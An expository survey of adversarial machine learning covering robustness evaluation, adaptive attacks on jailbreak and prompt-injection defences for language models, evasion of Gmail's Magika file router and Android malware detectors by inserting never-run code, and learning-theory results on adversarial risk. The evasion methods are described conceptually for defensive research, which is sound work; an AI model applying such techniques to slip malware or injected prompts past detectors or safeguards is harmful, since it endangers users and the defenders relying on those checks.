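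A claim of robustness covers every attack the threat model permits. If r(a) is the detection rate under attack a, the claim is about the smallest r(a) over all permitted attacks. Testing a single attack gives an upper bound on that minimum, and the bound may be far above it. *Too Big to FAIL* (Dumitraş, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) criticises researchers for testing defences against the output of one attack algorithm rather than a general class of adversaries. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, comes closer to the minimum.

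By 2018, new attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers reported. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign they call "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker who knows the model can always ignore that knowledge, so knowing more should never lower the attacker's success rate. If it does, the attack used to test the defence was poor.

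Researchers made the same mistake with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences, which mark or repeat the trusted text in a prompt, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. In a competition, more than 500 participants got past the same two defences hundreds of times.

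These attackers had large computing budgets because the aim was to find out whether each defence works at all. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is far weaker than encryption. They are right, but such a defence might still be useful to a company whose attackers are mostly poor or impatient. The company would need to know how much time and computing each successful attack took, which a success rate doesn't show.

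### Faults in recent tests

Adaptive tests are now the accepted standard, but they are hard to do well. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents can break published defences for image classifiers, notes that even expert researchers find these defences challenging to evaluate. A test can go wrong in any part of the threat model.

The fault may be in the software that carries out the strategy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored each by how close its results came to the best that any of the attacks achieved. One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the same images, because of details such as the number of restarts. A tester who used the second library would overestimate the classifier's robustness. Even a score of 100% would only mean that an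 attack matched the best known results.

In other tests, the attacker has the wrong goal. Some defences give a classifier extra "dummy" labels so that attacks end in a harmless error. Standard attack programs search for any label other than the correct one, so they stop at a dummy label without searching for an error that would do harm. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), this has led researchers to severely overestimate such defences.

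Limits on the attacker's capability can hide weaknesses too. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, points out that some detectors read only part of a file. If the test attack adds its content outside that part, the detector doesn't read the change and appears robust. An attacker who knew this would put the changes in the part the detector reads.

Liu and colleagues report that their PDF detector kept 100% robustness against the strongest attacks they tried that produce working files, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. This is much better than the 2013 detectors achieved, but like the 0.025% figure, it applies only to the attacks tested. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests combinations of defences for language models, sets a useful example. Its results all come from an attacker who knows the defence, except for one defence where the budget didn't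 allow an adaptive test, and the paper identifies that exception. Where a proof is available, as for some of the detectors in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), it can replace the search for attacks.

### A threat model for Gmail's file router

Gmail runs its most thorough checks on only some attachments. After a quick search for known malware, a neural network called Magika identifies the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that specialises in Windows programs.

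Gmail originally used the same version of Magika that Google had released to the public, so an attacker could know every parameter. In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. Google has since deployed a hardened version and keeps some information about it secret. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes now succeeds 20% of the time. Because both the model and the attacker's knowledge changed, these results don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the secrets leaked.

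A threat model for the hardened version might look like this. The pass mark is invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get one particular malicious file sent to the wrong scanner |
| Knowledge | How Magika works, but not the secrets of the deployed version |
| Capability | Change up to 50 bytes, provided the file still does its damage |
| Strategy | The best attack that the testers can devise |
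| Pass mark | The attacker reaches the goal at most 25% of the time |

With an attack success rate of 20%, Magika passes when the attacker's goal is to get one particular malicious file to the wrong scanner. But an attacker who only wants to get some malware into an inbox can easily prepare ten files and needs only one to succeed. If the ten are as varied as the files in the test, the chance that at least one goes to the wrong scanner is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and Magika fails. If they are near-copies of one another, they may well succeed or fail together, and the chance would be closer to 20%.

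Changing other lines could also alter the verdict. A malware author has no reason to stop at 50 bytes, and a higher limit would probably raise the success rate. Defining success as "delivered to the inbox" instead of "sent to the wrong scanner" would lower the rate, because the wrong scanner may still catch the file. Nasr and colleagues mostly measured how often they could fool Magika and demonstrated evasion of the whole system only as a proof of concept.

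## Android malware: attacks limited to programs that still work

The PDF experiment altered keyword counts, on the assumption that an attacker could easily build a file to match them. This is often difficult with programs. A detector for Android malware turns each app into a list of numbers, but the attacker has to deliver an app that runs. Park noted in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) that many proposed attacks on malware detectors produce only a list of feature values, not a program.

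Researchers call the set of possible lists the feature space, and the set of real objects, such as apps or emails, the problem space. A perturbation set defined in feature space can leave out lists that an attacker could produce, and it can include lists that no program produces. For example, a Windows malware detector may record which system functions a program imports and how many it imports in total. An attack that changes each number separately may produce a list with three named functions and a total of two.

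The set can also leave out programs the attacker could easily write. One early attack on Android detectors changed at most 20 features. A malware author who copies an advertising library from a harmless app might add 50 features in a few minutes, but a limit of 20 would exclude the resulting program.

If an evaluation includes feature lists that no working program could have, the detector looks weaker than it is, and a defender who trains against those lists may lose accuracy without gaining security. Leaving out working programs that an attacker could build is more dangerous, because it makes the detector look stronger than it is.

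### Four constraints on a real attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal account of attacks on real objects. Let z be a program and φ the feature map that turns z into a list of features x = φ(z). This map has no inverse, because many programs share the same list and some lists belong to no program. It also has no gradient. An attacker can calculate how an image classifier's score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't.

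The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to a malicious program z, and the result T(z) has to satisfy four constraints:

- Available transformations: T uses only changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code.
- Preserved semantics: z and T(z) give the same results on every test in a stated set.
- Plausibility: someone who inspects T(z) would take it for an ordinary program.
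- Robustness to preprocessing: for every clean-up step A that the defender might run first, such as deleting unused code, A(T(z)) = T(z).

The last condition is stricter than the attacker needs. If the clean-up step deletes a harmless leftover, the equation no longer holds, but the cleaned app may still get past the detector.

These constraints fill in the "capability" line of Biggio and colleagues' template. The attacker's problem is then to find

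T* = the T that minimises f(φ(T(z))), subject to the four constraints

where f is negative when the detector labels the program harmless.

### Side effects, and when an attack exists

Suppose an attacker wants to change the features by δ. The program that comes out usually has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, the extra changes needed to keep the program valid. An inserted function call needs parameters, for instance, and the code that supplies them has features of its own. In one example from *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), adding a single web address to an app also brought in a class of telephony functions.

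In an invented example, a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.5 and flags anything above 0. The attacker adds a web address with a weight of −2.0, expecting a score of −0.5. But the code around the address also adds a telephony function with a weight of 0.9 and a network function with a weight of −0.1, so the score is 0.3 and the detector still flags the app.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when an attack exists. Let Ω be the set of feature changes that the four constraints allow. The first theorem is that a real attack can exist only if some change in Ω evades the detector. This is true because if T(z) evades the detector, then φ(T(z)) − x is a change in Ω that also evades it.

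A defender can use this to draw conclusions about programs from proofs about lists of numbers. But Ω must contain the features of every program the attacker could produce. If Ω is instead set by an arbitrary limit of 20 changed features, the theorem does not rule out the attack that copies in the advertising library.

The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. An attack exists if some change in Ω evades the detector and the attacker can produce every change in Ω exactly, with no side effects. Attackers can roughly do this with images, where they can set each pixel independently, but rarely with software. In the invented case, a change in Ω might evade the detector, but the attacker would still have to search for a program that evades it. One such program would be enough for an attack to exist, but Pierazzi and colleagues require that the attacker can produce every change because the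 attacker may not know which program that is.

### Evading two Android detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues then built such an attack. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They took the labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners on a file, so the ground truth was the combined output of other detectors. They labeled an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest.

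The attacks targeted DREBIN, a linear detector that records whether an app contains particular permissions, function calls, web addresses and other components. They also targeted Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker must change more features. Both detectors were trained on a random 66% of the apps, and the attacker knew everything about each one.

The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It placed each piece behind a condition that is always false but that automated code analysis can't easily recognise as false. The copied code should therefore never run, so the malware should behave as before. The attack could add at most one new permission per piece of code, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

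Every altered app that the software managed to build evaded its detector. Changing an app usually took less than 100 seconds. The software failed on some apps, and Pierazzi and colleagues excluded those from the success rate because bugs in a research tool caused the failures. When the goal was only to cross the detector's threshold, the software worked on 89.5% of apps against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM. When the goal was a score typical of harmless apps, it worked on 85% and 73.3%, respectively.

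The success rate also covers only malware that the detector had caught before the attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM 4,108. If we count every app that the software failed to build as caught, the simpler attack raises the share of all malware that DREBIN misses from 10% to about 91%, and the share that Sec-SVM misses from 31% to about 86%. Sec-SVM's extra robustness in feature space therefore reduced the share of missed malware only slightly under this attack, although it forced the attacker to add more features.

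### Whether the altered apps still worked

Pierazzi and colleagues relied mainly on the design of the attack to preserve the malware's behaviour. They also installed and started each altered app on an emulator, which shows that the app isn't completely broken but not that its malicious functions still work.

Scano and colleagues tested the attack more strictly in 2026. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, using the same strategy for pressing buttons. An altered app passed if it didn't crash, its inserted code stayed inactive, and it called the monitored functions that the original had called.

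With the original code, Scano and colleagues could build only 4 of 100 apps altered to evade DREBIN and none of those altered to evade Sec-SVM. None of the four ran properly. After one repair to the software, all the apps could be built, but none of the 50 they tested ran. After a second repair, all 50 ran without crashing. The results table lists 32 of them as passing the full test, but the figure in the text is 38. Scano and colleagues think the added conditions sometimes changed which functions the app called.

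The side effects were also larger than planned. The repaired attack changed an average of 20.7 features per app against DREBIN, instead of the expected 5.0, and 26.6 against Sec-SVM, instead of the expected 13.3.

The detectors are still vulnerable to attacks that keep apps working. Scano and colleagues' own attack, which makes smaller changes and can also disguise existing code, evaded both detectors every time, and 46 of 50 apps passed the full test. Two of the four failures also occurred when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt the app without changing it, and the monitoring software caused the other two.

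The test makes a large difference for other attacks. AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that requires no knowledge of the detector, evaded DREBIN 84% of the time on one dataset. Only 56% of its altered apps passed the full test, so Scano and colleagues estimate that it produced a working, undetected app 48% of the time.

### Training on examples that could not exist

Realistic attacks are slow to run, so defenders would like to train on unrealistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works. For Windows malware, producing one realistic example took 45 seconds, about 22,650 times as long as an unrealistic one.

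They trained classifiers on each kind of example and then ran realistic attacks on the classifiers. The table gives the share of attack inputs that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Replace words with synonyms | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | Replace words with synonyms | 12% | 19% | 43% |
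| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | Change traffic features while keeping them consistent | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | Edit the program and check that it runs | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The unrealistic text examples contained misspellings such as "pKorly" for "poorly". For botnets and Windows malware, the unrealistic attack changed feature values regardless of whether they could occur together.

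Training on unrealistic examples worked perfectly for the botnet detector, partly helped with text, and did almost nothing for Windows malware. Raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 barely changed the result.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the examples lie in feature space. In the botnet case, the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved the features in nearly the same direction and relied mostly on the number of bytes sent from one network port. In the malware case, the directions were much less alike. The realistic attack also moved programs an average of 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly labelled harmless program, compared with 0.02 times for the unrealistic attack.

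The malware comparison therefore varies both the size of the change and its realism, so training on an unrealistic attack that made larger changes in the right directions might have helped. But following some rules about valid features wasn't enough. One attack in the study preserved known relationships between features, such as the one between named imports and their total, and training on its examples left the detector at 75.8%.

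The figures for realistic training also need care, because the botnet and malware detectors faced the same attack in training and in testing.

### Hardening with REPLICANT

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the attack changes. The REPLICANT program learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to malware. McFadden and colleagues used it to harden a detector over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained REPLICANT against the detector, added the successful evasions to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector. For comparison, they hardened other copies of the detector with the older attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, which always picks the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most.

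They did this for seven Android detectors and attacked the results with both methods. The attackers had full access to the detectors. The table gives the average share of malware that got past them.

| Detectors hardened with | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by the older method |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The older method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Both methods used the same collection of code pieces, so realism doesn't explain the difference. The older attack reuses the same few pieces, and a detector trained on its output learns to resist those. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the detector trains on all of them. The averages hide some weak results, however. One detector hardened with REPLICANT still let through 51% of the malware from the older attack.

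Hardening with REPLICANT also reduced accuracy. In the first month of use, the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with REPLICANT and to 77.3 with the older method.

McFadden and colleagues then hardened detectors using only half of the code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use all the pieces. Against detectors hardened with the older method, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The detectors lost nearly all their protection even though the added pieces, like the originals, were harmless code copied from other apps.

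Regular retraining could help, since malware changes anyway. When McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors monthly and included new REPLICANT attacks each time, an attacker succeeded only 0.6% of the time over three years. But that attacker's strategy stayed fixed, and a hardened detector that was never updated did even better against a fixed strategy, with an attack success rate of 0.1%. These low rates are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who also adapts.

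Another reason for caution about all the REPLICANT results is that some of the successful attacks might fail as real apps. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of harmless code would affect the features, then ran the attacks on lists of features. They treat copying this code as safe by design, but Scano and colleagues found that a version of the technique had unplanned side effects and often changed what the app did.

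### No algorithm can check every program

No algorithm can decide which programs still do the damage. Fred Cohen proved this for viruses (programs that infect other programs) in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). The obvious repair, defining the perturbation set as all programs that still do the damage, would therefore leave no general way to check whether a program belongs to the set.

No checker can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. Suppose a checker D could. Someone could then write a program V that runs D on V's own code and infects other programs only if D classifies V as not a virus. D would misclassify V either way, because V infects other programs if D classifies it as not a virus and infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus.

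Cohen used a similar argument to show that no algorithm can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Each version runs the checker on the pair. If the checker returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it returns "different", they behave identically. Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1951, which covers every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

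This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about most of them or that sometimes answers "unsure". Cohen points out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, for example by looking for its first line, and that a new virus can get past any particular detector, for example by changing that line. Evans concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that we have to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

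Running the program doesn't avoid the difficulty, because malware can behave harmlessly during a test. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of undecidable problems in malware analysis includes detecting trigger-based behaviour, such as waiting for a certain date. Pierazzi and colleagues accept this limit and define preserved semantics by a stated set of tests.

### What a list of safe changes leaves out

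Researchers usually get around the problem by starting from a program they already know to be malicious and allowing only changes that should leave its behaviour alone. The perturbation set becomes

A(z) = { T(z) : T is a sequence of changes from the list }

Each altered program keeps the correct label of the original program z, so nobody has to judge it separately. Researchers only have to argue once, for each type of change, that the change is safe. Adding code that never runs is a good candidate for a safe change, although Scano and colleagues' results show that even this argument can fail when the change is implemented in software.

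The list makes precise results possible, but only about programs that the listed changes can produce. In the REPLICANT experiment, detectors hardened against half of the code pieces had little protection against attacks that used the full list, which included only code additions. An attacker who can also disguise or rewrite existing code has many more options.

Requiring the same behaviour is also stricter than requiring the same harm. Ransomware that switched to a different encryption method and reworded its demand would behave differently but do the same harm. Some of the apps that failed Scano and colleagues' test may still have been able to steal data. An app could also pass the test if it called the right function to send a text message but used the wrong number.

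An attacker can also work in the opposite direction, by adding malicious code to a harmless app. Pierazzi and colleagues say their method could do this, but they had no dataset that marked which lines of an app were malicious. A list of safe changes isn't enough to determine the correct label in this case. The original app is harmless, but whether the altered one is malicious depends on what the added code does, and the list was supposed to make it unnecessary to judge that.

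A defender who wants a proof can instead deliberately make the set too large. Certificates over byte edits do this by covering every file within a certain number of changes, whether or not it runs. By Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem, a proof for a larger set also covers the working programs inside it. But the detector must then give the same label to many files that no attacker would send, which may force it to mislabel some harmless ones.

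## Adversarial risk: extending the guarantees of learning theory

Tests on malware detectors show how often particular attacks succeed on particular programs. Learning theorists wanted a guarantee about inputs that nobody has seen yet, like the PAC guarantee, but one that still holds after an attacker has altered those inputs. They kept the form of the PAC guarantee and changed what counts as an error. A classifier h now errs on an input x if the attacker can get a wrong label from any x′ in the perturbation set A(x). The adversarial risk is the probability of this when x is a random draw from the distribution D:

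Pr[ some x′ in A(x) gets a wrong label from h ]

If the attacker can't change anything, A(x) contains only x, and the adversarial risk is the ordinary error. If the attacker can change x, we have to decide what "wrong" means for the changed input.

### Three meanings of a wrong label

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that researchers were using three definitions that differ in what they compare the classifier's answer with. As before, y(x) is the correct label of x.

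| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ y(x): the answer differs from the original's correct label |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ y(x′): the answer differs from the altered input's correct label |

A small spam filter shows the difference. Suppose a message can contain any combination of the words "pills", "cheap" and "free", and all eight combinations are equally likely. A message is spam exactly when it contains "pills", but the filter flags only messages with all three words. The attacker may add or remove one word, or leave the message unchanged.

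| Words in the message | Correct label | Filter's label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | legitimate | legitimate | no | no | yes |
| cheap | legitimate | legitimate | no | no | yes |
| free | legitimate | legitimate | no | no | yes |
| cheap, free | legitimate | legitimate | yes | yes | no |
| pills | spam | legitimate | no | yes | yes |
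| pills, cheap | spam | legitimate | yes | yes | yes |
| pills, free | spam | legitimate | yes | yes | yes |
| all three | spam | spam | yes | yes | yes |
| **Adversarial risk** | | | **50%** | **62.5%** | **87.5%** |

The fourth row explains much of the disagreement. If the attacker adds "pills" to a message with "cheap" and "free", the message becomes spam and the filter correctly flags it. The first two definitions still count this as a successful attack. In the first row, adding "pills" to an empty message creates spam that the filter passes, and only the third definition counts that as one.

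The gap is even wider for a perfect filter, which flags a message exactly when it mentions pills. The attacker can always change the filter's answer by adding or removing that word, so the risk is 100% under the first two definitions and zero under the third.

The definitions can also give different results for rules that a standard algorithm learns. Diochnos and colleagues tested an algorithm that starts with a rule requiring all 100 features and drops any feature that a positive training example lacks. When the correct rule required 20 or more features, the 7,232 random training examples almost never included a positive one, so the learned rule still required all 100. For a correct rule with 20 features, an attacker has to change about 50 features on average under the first two definitions, but only about 10 under the third.

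Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition. It is also the one needed for a security policy, since a mail provider wants to block any message that is spam when it arrives. But applying it requires knowing the correct label of every altered input. The second definition requires only the labels that come with the data, and it gives the same answer as the error-region definition if no change in A(x) alters the correct label. If the classifier is also right about every unaltered input, all three definitions agree.

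Most of the theory of robust learning uses the second definition and so depends on that condition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting "robust accuracy" measures stability, not correctness. Its example is a photograph of a rose hip, changed in several ways that are all equally large by the usual measure. With noise or blur added, the picture still shows a rose hip, but another change of the same size turns it into something else. A limit high enough to allow the noise also allows that other change, so a classifier that is stable within the limit must mislabel the picture that no longer shows a rose hip.

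### When small changes are always enough

For some distributions, no classifier with a realistic error rate can have a low adversarial risk. Suppose each input is a string of n bits, all strings are equally likely, and the attacker can flip up to r bits. Diochnos and colleagues proved that if a classifier has ordinary error μ, the attacker can raise its error-region risk to at least 50% with

r = √(n · ln(1/μ) / 2)

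flips. This holds for any classifier and any correct labelling. For μ = 1% it gives about 1.52 · √n, and for large n about 1.17 · √n is enough. With 10,000 bits, the attacker needs to flip only about 117 of them.

The reason is that, with so many bits, a small set of strings has many near neighbours. The strings that the classifier mislabels form its error region, which here contains 1% of all strings. The attacker succeeds on every string within r flips of this region, so we need to know the minimum number of such strings. A theorem from the 1960s shows that, among sets of a given size, a ball has the fewest neighbours. An example of a ball is the set of all strings with at most k ones.

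A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the error region is the ball of strings with 4,884 ones or fewer, which contains about 1% of all strings. Flipping up to 117 bits extends it to strings with up to about 5,000 ones, which are half of all strings. Another 117 flips extend it to strings with up to about 5,117 ones, which are about 99%. Any other error region of the same size grows at least as fast.

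Reducing the ordinary error helps very little. If the classifier mislabelled only one string in a million, the attacker would need about 238 flips instead of 117 to reach 50%. Mathematicians call this behaviour concentration of measure, and it also occurs for other distributions. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), researchers have proved similar results for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube. If we divide such a space into a few parts of non-negligible size, most points lie close to a part other than their own.

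That must also be true when the correct labels define the parts. On such a distribution, small changes would often turn spam into legitimate mail, and the assumption behind the second definition would fail. People's labels for photographs are stable under small changes, which suggests that photographs aren't spread out this way. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a person is a robust classifier of images, so these theorems cannot rule out robust image classifiers.

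*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the results as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain real adversarial examples by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the proofs need each class to be spread smoothly over the space. If the classes are instead concentrated in small regions, the theorems don't apply, but a robust classifier may still be impossible. One would exist if the classes were also well separated, but checking this separation for natural images is generally intractable.

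The theorems also show only that a successful change exists. An attacker still has to find it, which may take more computing power than anyone has.

### Robust learning and VC dimension

If the distribution allows a robust classifier, the next problem is learning one from examples. The proof of the PAC guarantee for a finite family H used the number of rules in H. Most useful families are infinite, so learning theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. A family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the family produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

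Consider rules that flag a message when its score exceeds a threshold. They can label any single message either way, depending on the threshold. But with two messages, no threshold flags the one with the lower score and passes the other, so the VC dimension is 1. A linear filter with 1,000 features has VC dimension 1,001. If some rule in the family is perfect, ordinary PAC learning needs on the order of

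(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The best learners reach this number by combining several rules. Returning any single rule that fits the examples also works, but it may take more of them, by a factor of up to about ln(1/ε).

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) studied learning when the adversarial risk, under the second definition, must stay below ε. The natural method is robust training, which returns the rule in H that the attacker could exploit on the fewest training examples. They proved that robust training can fail no matter how many examples the learner has, even if the VC dimension of H is 1 and some rule in H has zero adversarial risk.

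Here is a small version of their construction. There are 30 kinds of spam, and every rule in H flags all of them in their original form. But each rule has holes at 10 of the kinds, meaning it passes one particular altered version of each. For every choice of 10 kinds, H has a rule with holes there. No two rules pass the same altered message, so the VC dimension is at most 1. Shattering two messages would require one rule that passes both and another that passes only the first, so two rules would pass the same message.

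Suppose only 20 of the 30 kinds occur in real mail. The rule with holes at the other 10 kinds has no adversarial risk. The learner sees examples of 10 real kinds and picks a rule with no holes at those kinds. That rule's 10 holes are therefore among the 20 kinds the learner hasn't seen, half of which occur in real mail. On average, the attacker can exploit 5 of the 20 real kinds, which is a risk of 25%.

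More examples would solve this particular problem, but any given number of examples is too few for a large enough version of it. Montasser and colleagues combined versions of every size into a single family on which every "proper" learner (one that has to return a rule from H) fails.

An "improper" learner can return a rule outside H, such as the majority vote of any three rules in H. Each altered message is missed by at most one rule in H, so at least two of the three flag it. The vote therefore misses no altered messages, although every rule in H misses ten. Montasser and colleagues proved more generally that, for any perturbation set, an improper learner can robustly learn any family of finite VC dimension.

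### The number of examples needed

The bound in the 2019 proof requires far more examples than ordinary learning does. It grows with d · d*, where d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension, found by exchanging the roles of rules and inputs. For some families, d* is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so with d = 20 the product can reach about 42 million. The known bounds were still exponential in the VC dimension in early 2025, according to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025).

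Two papers closed this gap in 2026. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) showed that if some rule in H has zero adversarial risk, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples are enough, as in ordinary learning. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved the same result by a different method. It also showed that when no rule in H has zero adversarial risk, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the lowest adversarial risk in H. Both bounds are the best possible, up to constant factors, for a guarantee that covers every perturbation set.

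Both methods run robust training on many random selections from the training data and take a vote among the resulting rules. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version uses every subset of the examples, and they give a short proof for the case where some rule is perfect. They take m examples, leave one out, and hold a vote among the rules trained on all subsets of the rest. Let q be the number of examples for which the attacker can make this vote wrong when that example is left out. For each of these q examples, fix one altered version z that the vote gets wrong.

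1. At least half of the rules trained without the example are wrong about its z. These are at least a quarter of the rules trained on subsets of all m examples.
2. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce rules that are wrong about q/5 or more of the z's.
3. A rule trained with an example is right about its z, because robust training covers every altered version. A subset whose rule gets q/5 particular z's wrong must therefore omit all the corresponding examples, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
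4. For q above d, a family of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q inputs. So 1/16 can be no larger than (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5).

When d is at least 1, the last inequality fails once q reaches 60d, so the attacker can beat the vote on fewer than 60d of the left-out examples. A new message comes from the same distribution as the examples, so the expected adversarial risk is at most about 60d/m. If d is 10, this bound falls to 1% with 60,000 examples. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation set because the proof uses only one altered version of each example.

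Voting over all subsets is impossible in practice, but a random sample of them is enough. Montasser's method needs a number of training runs proportional to d*, and he proved that some families require at least d* runs, no matter how many examples are available. In ordinary learning, a vote among three rules can be enough. For linear filters, d* equals d, so the method needs fewer runs than in the worst case.

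Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case over all distributions. On a particular distribution, however, it can need many more. Montasser and colleagues cite an example in which the inputs come from two bell-shaped clouds of points. As the number of features grows, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning stays constant, while the number needed for robust learning increases roughly with the square root of the number of features.

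The guarantee also depends on how good the best rule in H is. If every filter in the family lets an attacker disguise 40% of spam, the guarantee is only 40% plus ε. A family can even be robustly learnable when none of its filters is useful against the attacker. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* notes that every family is easy to learn robustly if the attacker can turn any message into any other. Any filter that uses both labels then has an adversarial risk of 100%, so the best choice is to give every message the more common label.

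Finally, the proofs assume that robust training finds the best rule in H. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a robust classifier exists for some tasks but no efficient algorithm can learn it.

### Arbitrary inputs, with permission to abstain

All these results require a perturbation set. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement by allowing the classifier to reject inputs instead of labelling them. The attacker may submit any input.

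Their learner first trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P. Next, n new inputs are drawn from P, and the attacker, who knows h and the learning algorithm, replaces as many of them as desired. The learner sees the whole resulting batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to reject. If the correct rule belongs to a family of VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the learner accepts and mislabels and the share of the original n inputs that it would reject are at most

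ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

With a million examples, ε is about 2% when d = 10 and about 20% for a linear filter with 1,000 features. It shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this slower rate in general.

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a rule in the family that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on enough of the inputs not yet rejected to make up more than a fraction ε of the whole batch. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when it finds no such rule, after at most 1/ε rounds.

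The correct rule is in the family and agrees with h on the training examples. If h still mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would be one that Rejectron could find, so Rejectron wouldn't have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects other inputs from the same distribution.

Suppose a mail provider collects a million messages before delivering any, and a spammer replaces 300,000 of them with copies of one advertisement that h mislabels. An ordinary filter would deliver every copy. Rejectron treats identical messages alike, so it must either accept all the copies or reject them all. If ε is 2%, the guarantee allows at most 20,000 errors, so Rejectron rejects them all. But if the spammer sent only 15,000 copies, Rejectron could accept every one and still meet the guarantee.

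The drawback of this protection is that Rejectron may reject up to 20,000 messages that nobody altered. It may also reject every message the spammer altered, so if there are 300,000 of those, the total could reach 320,000, or 32% of the batch. No useful limit on rejections is possible without a limit on how much the attacker changes. The provider still has to decide what to do with the rejected messages. If people review them, they need to check identical copies only once, but a spammer who varies the copies could overwhelm them.

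The same problem arises without an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 that is then given scans of patients with COVID-19. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, the learner may reject them all.

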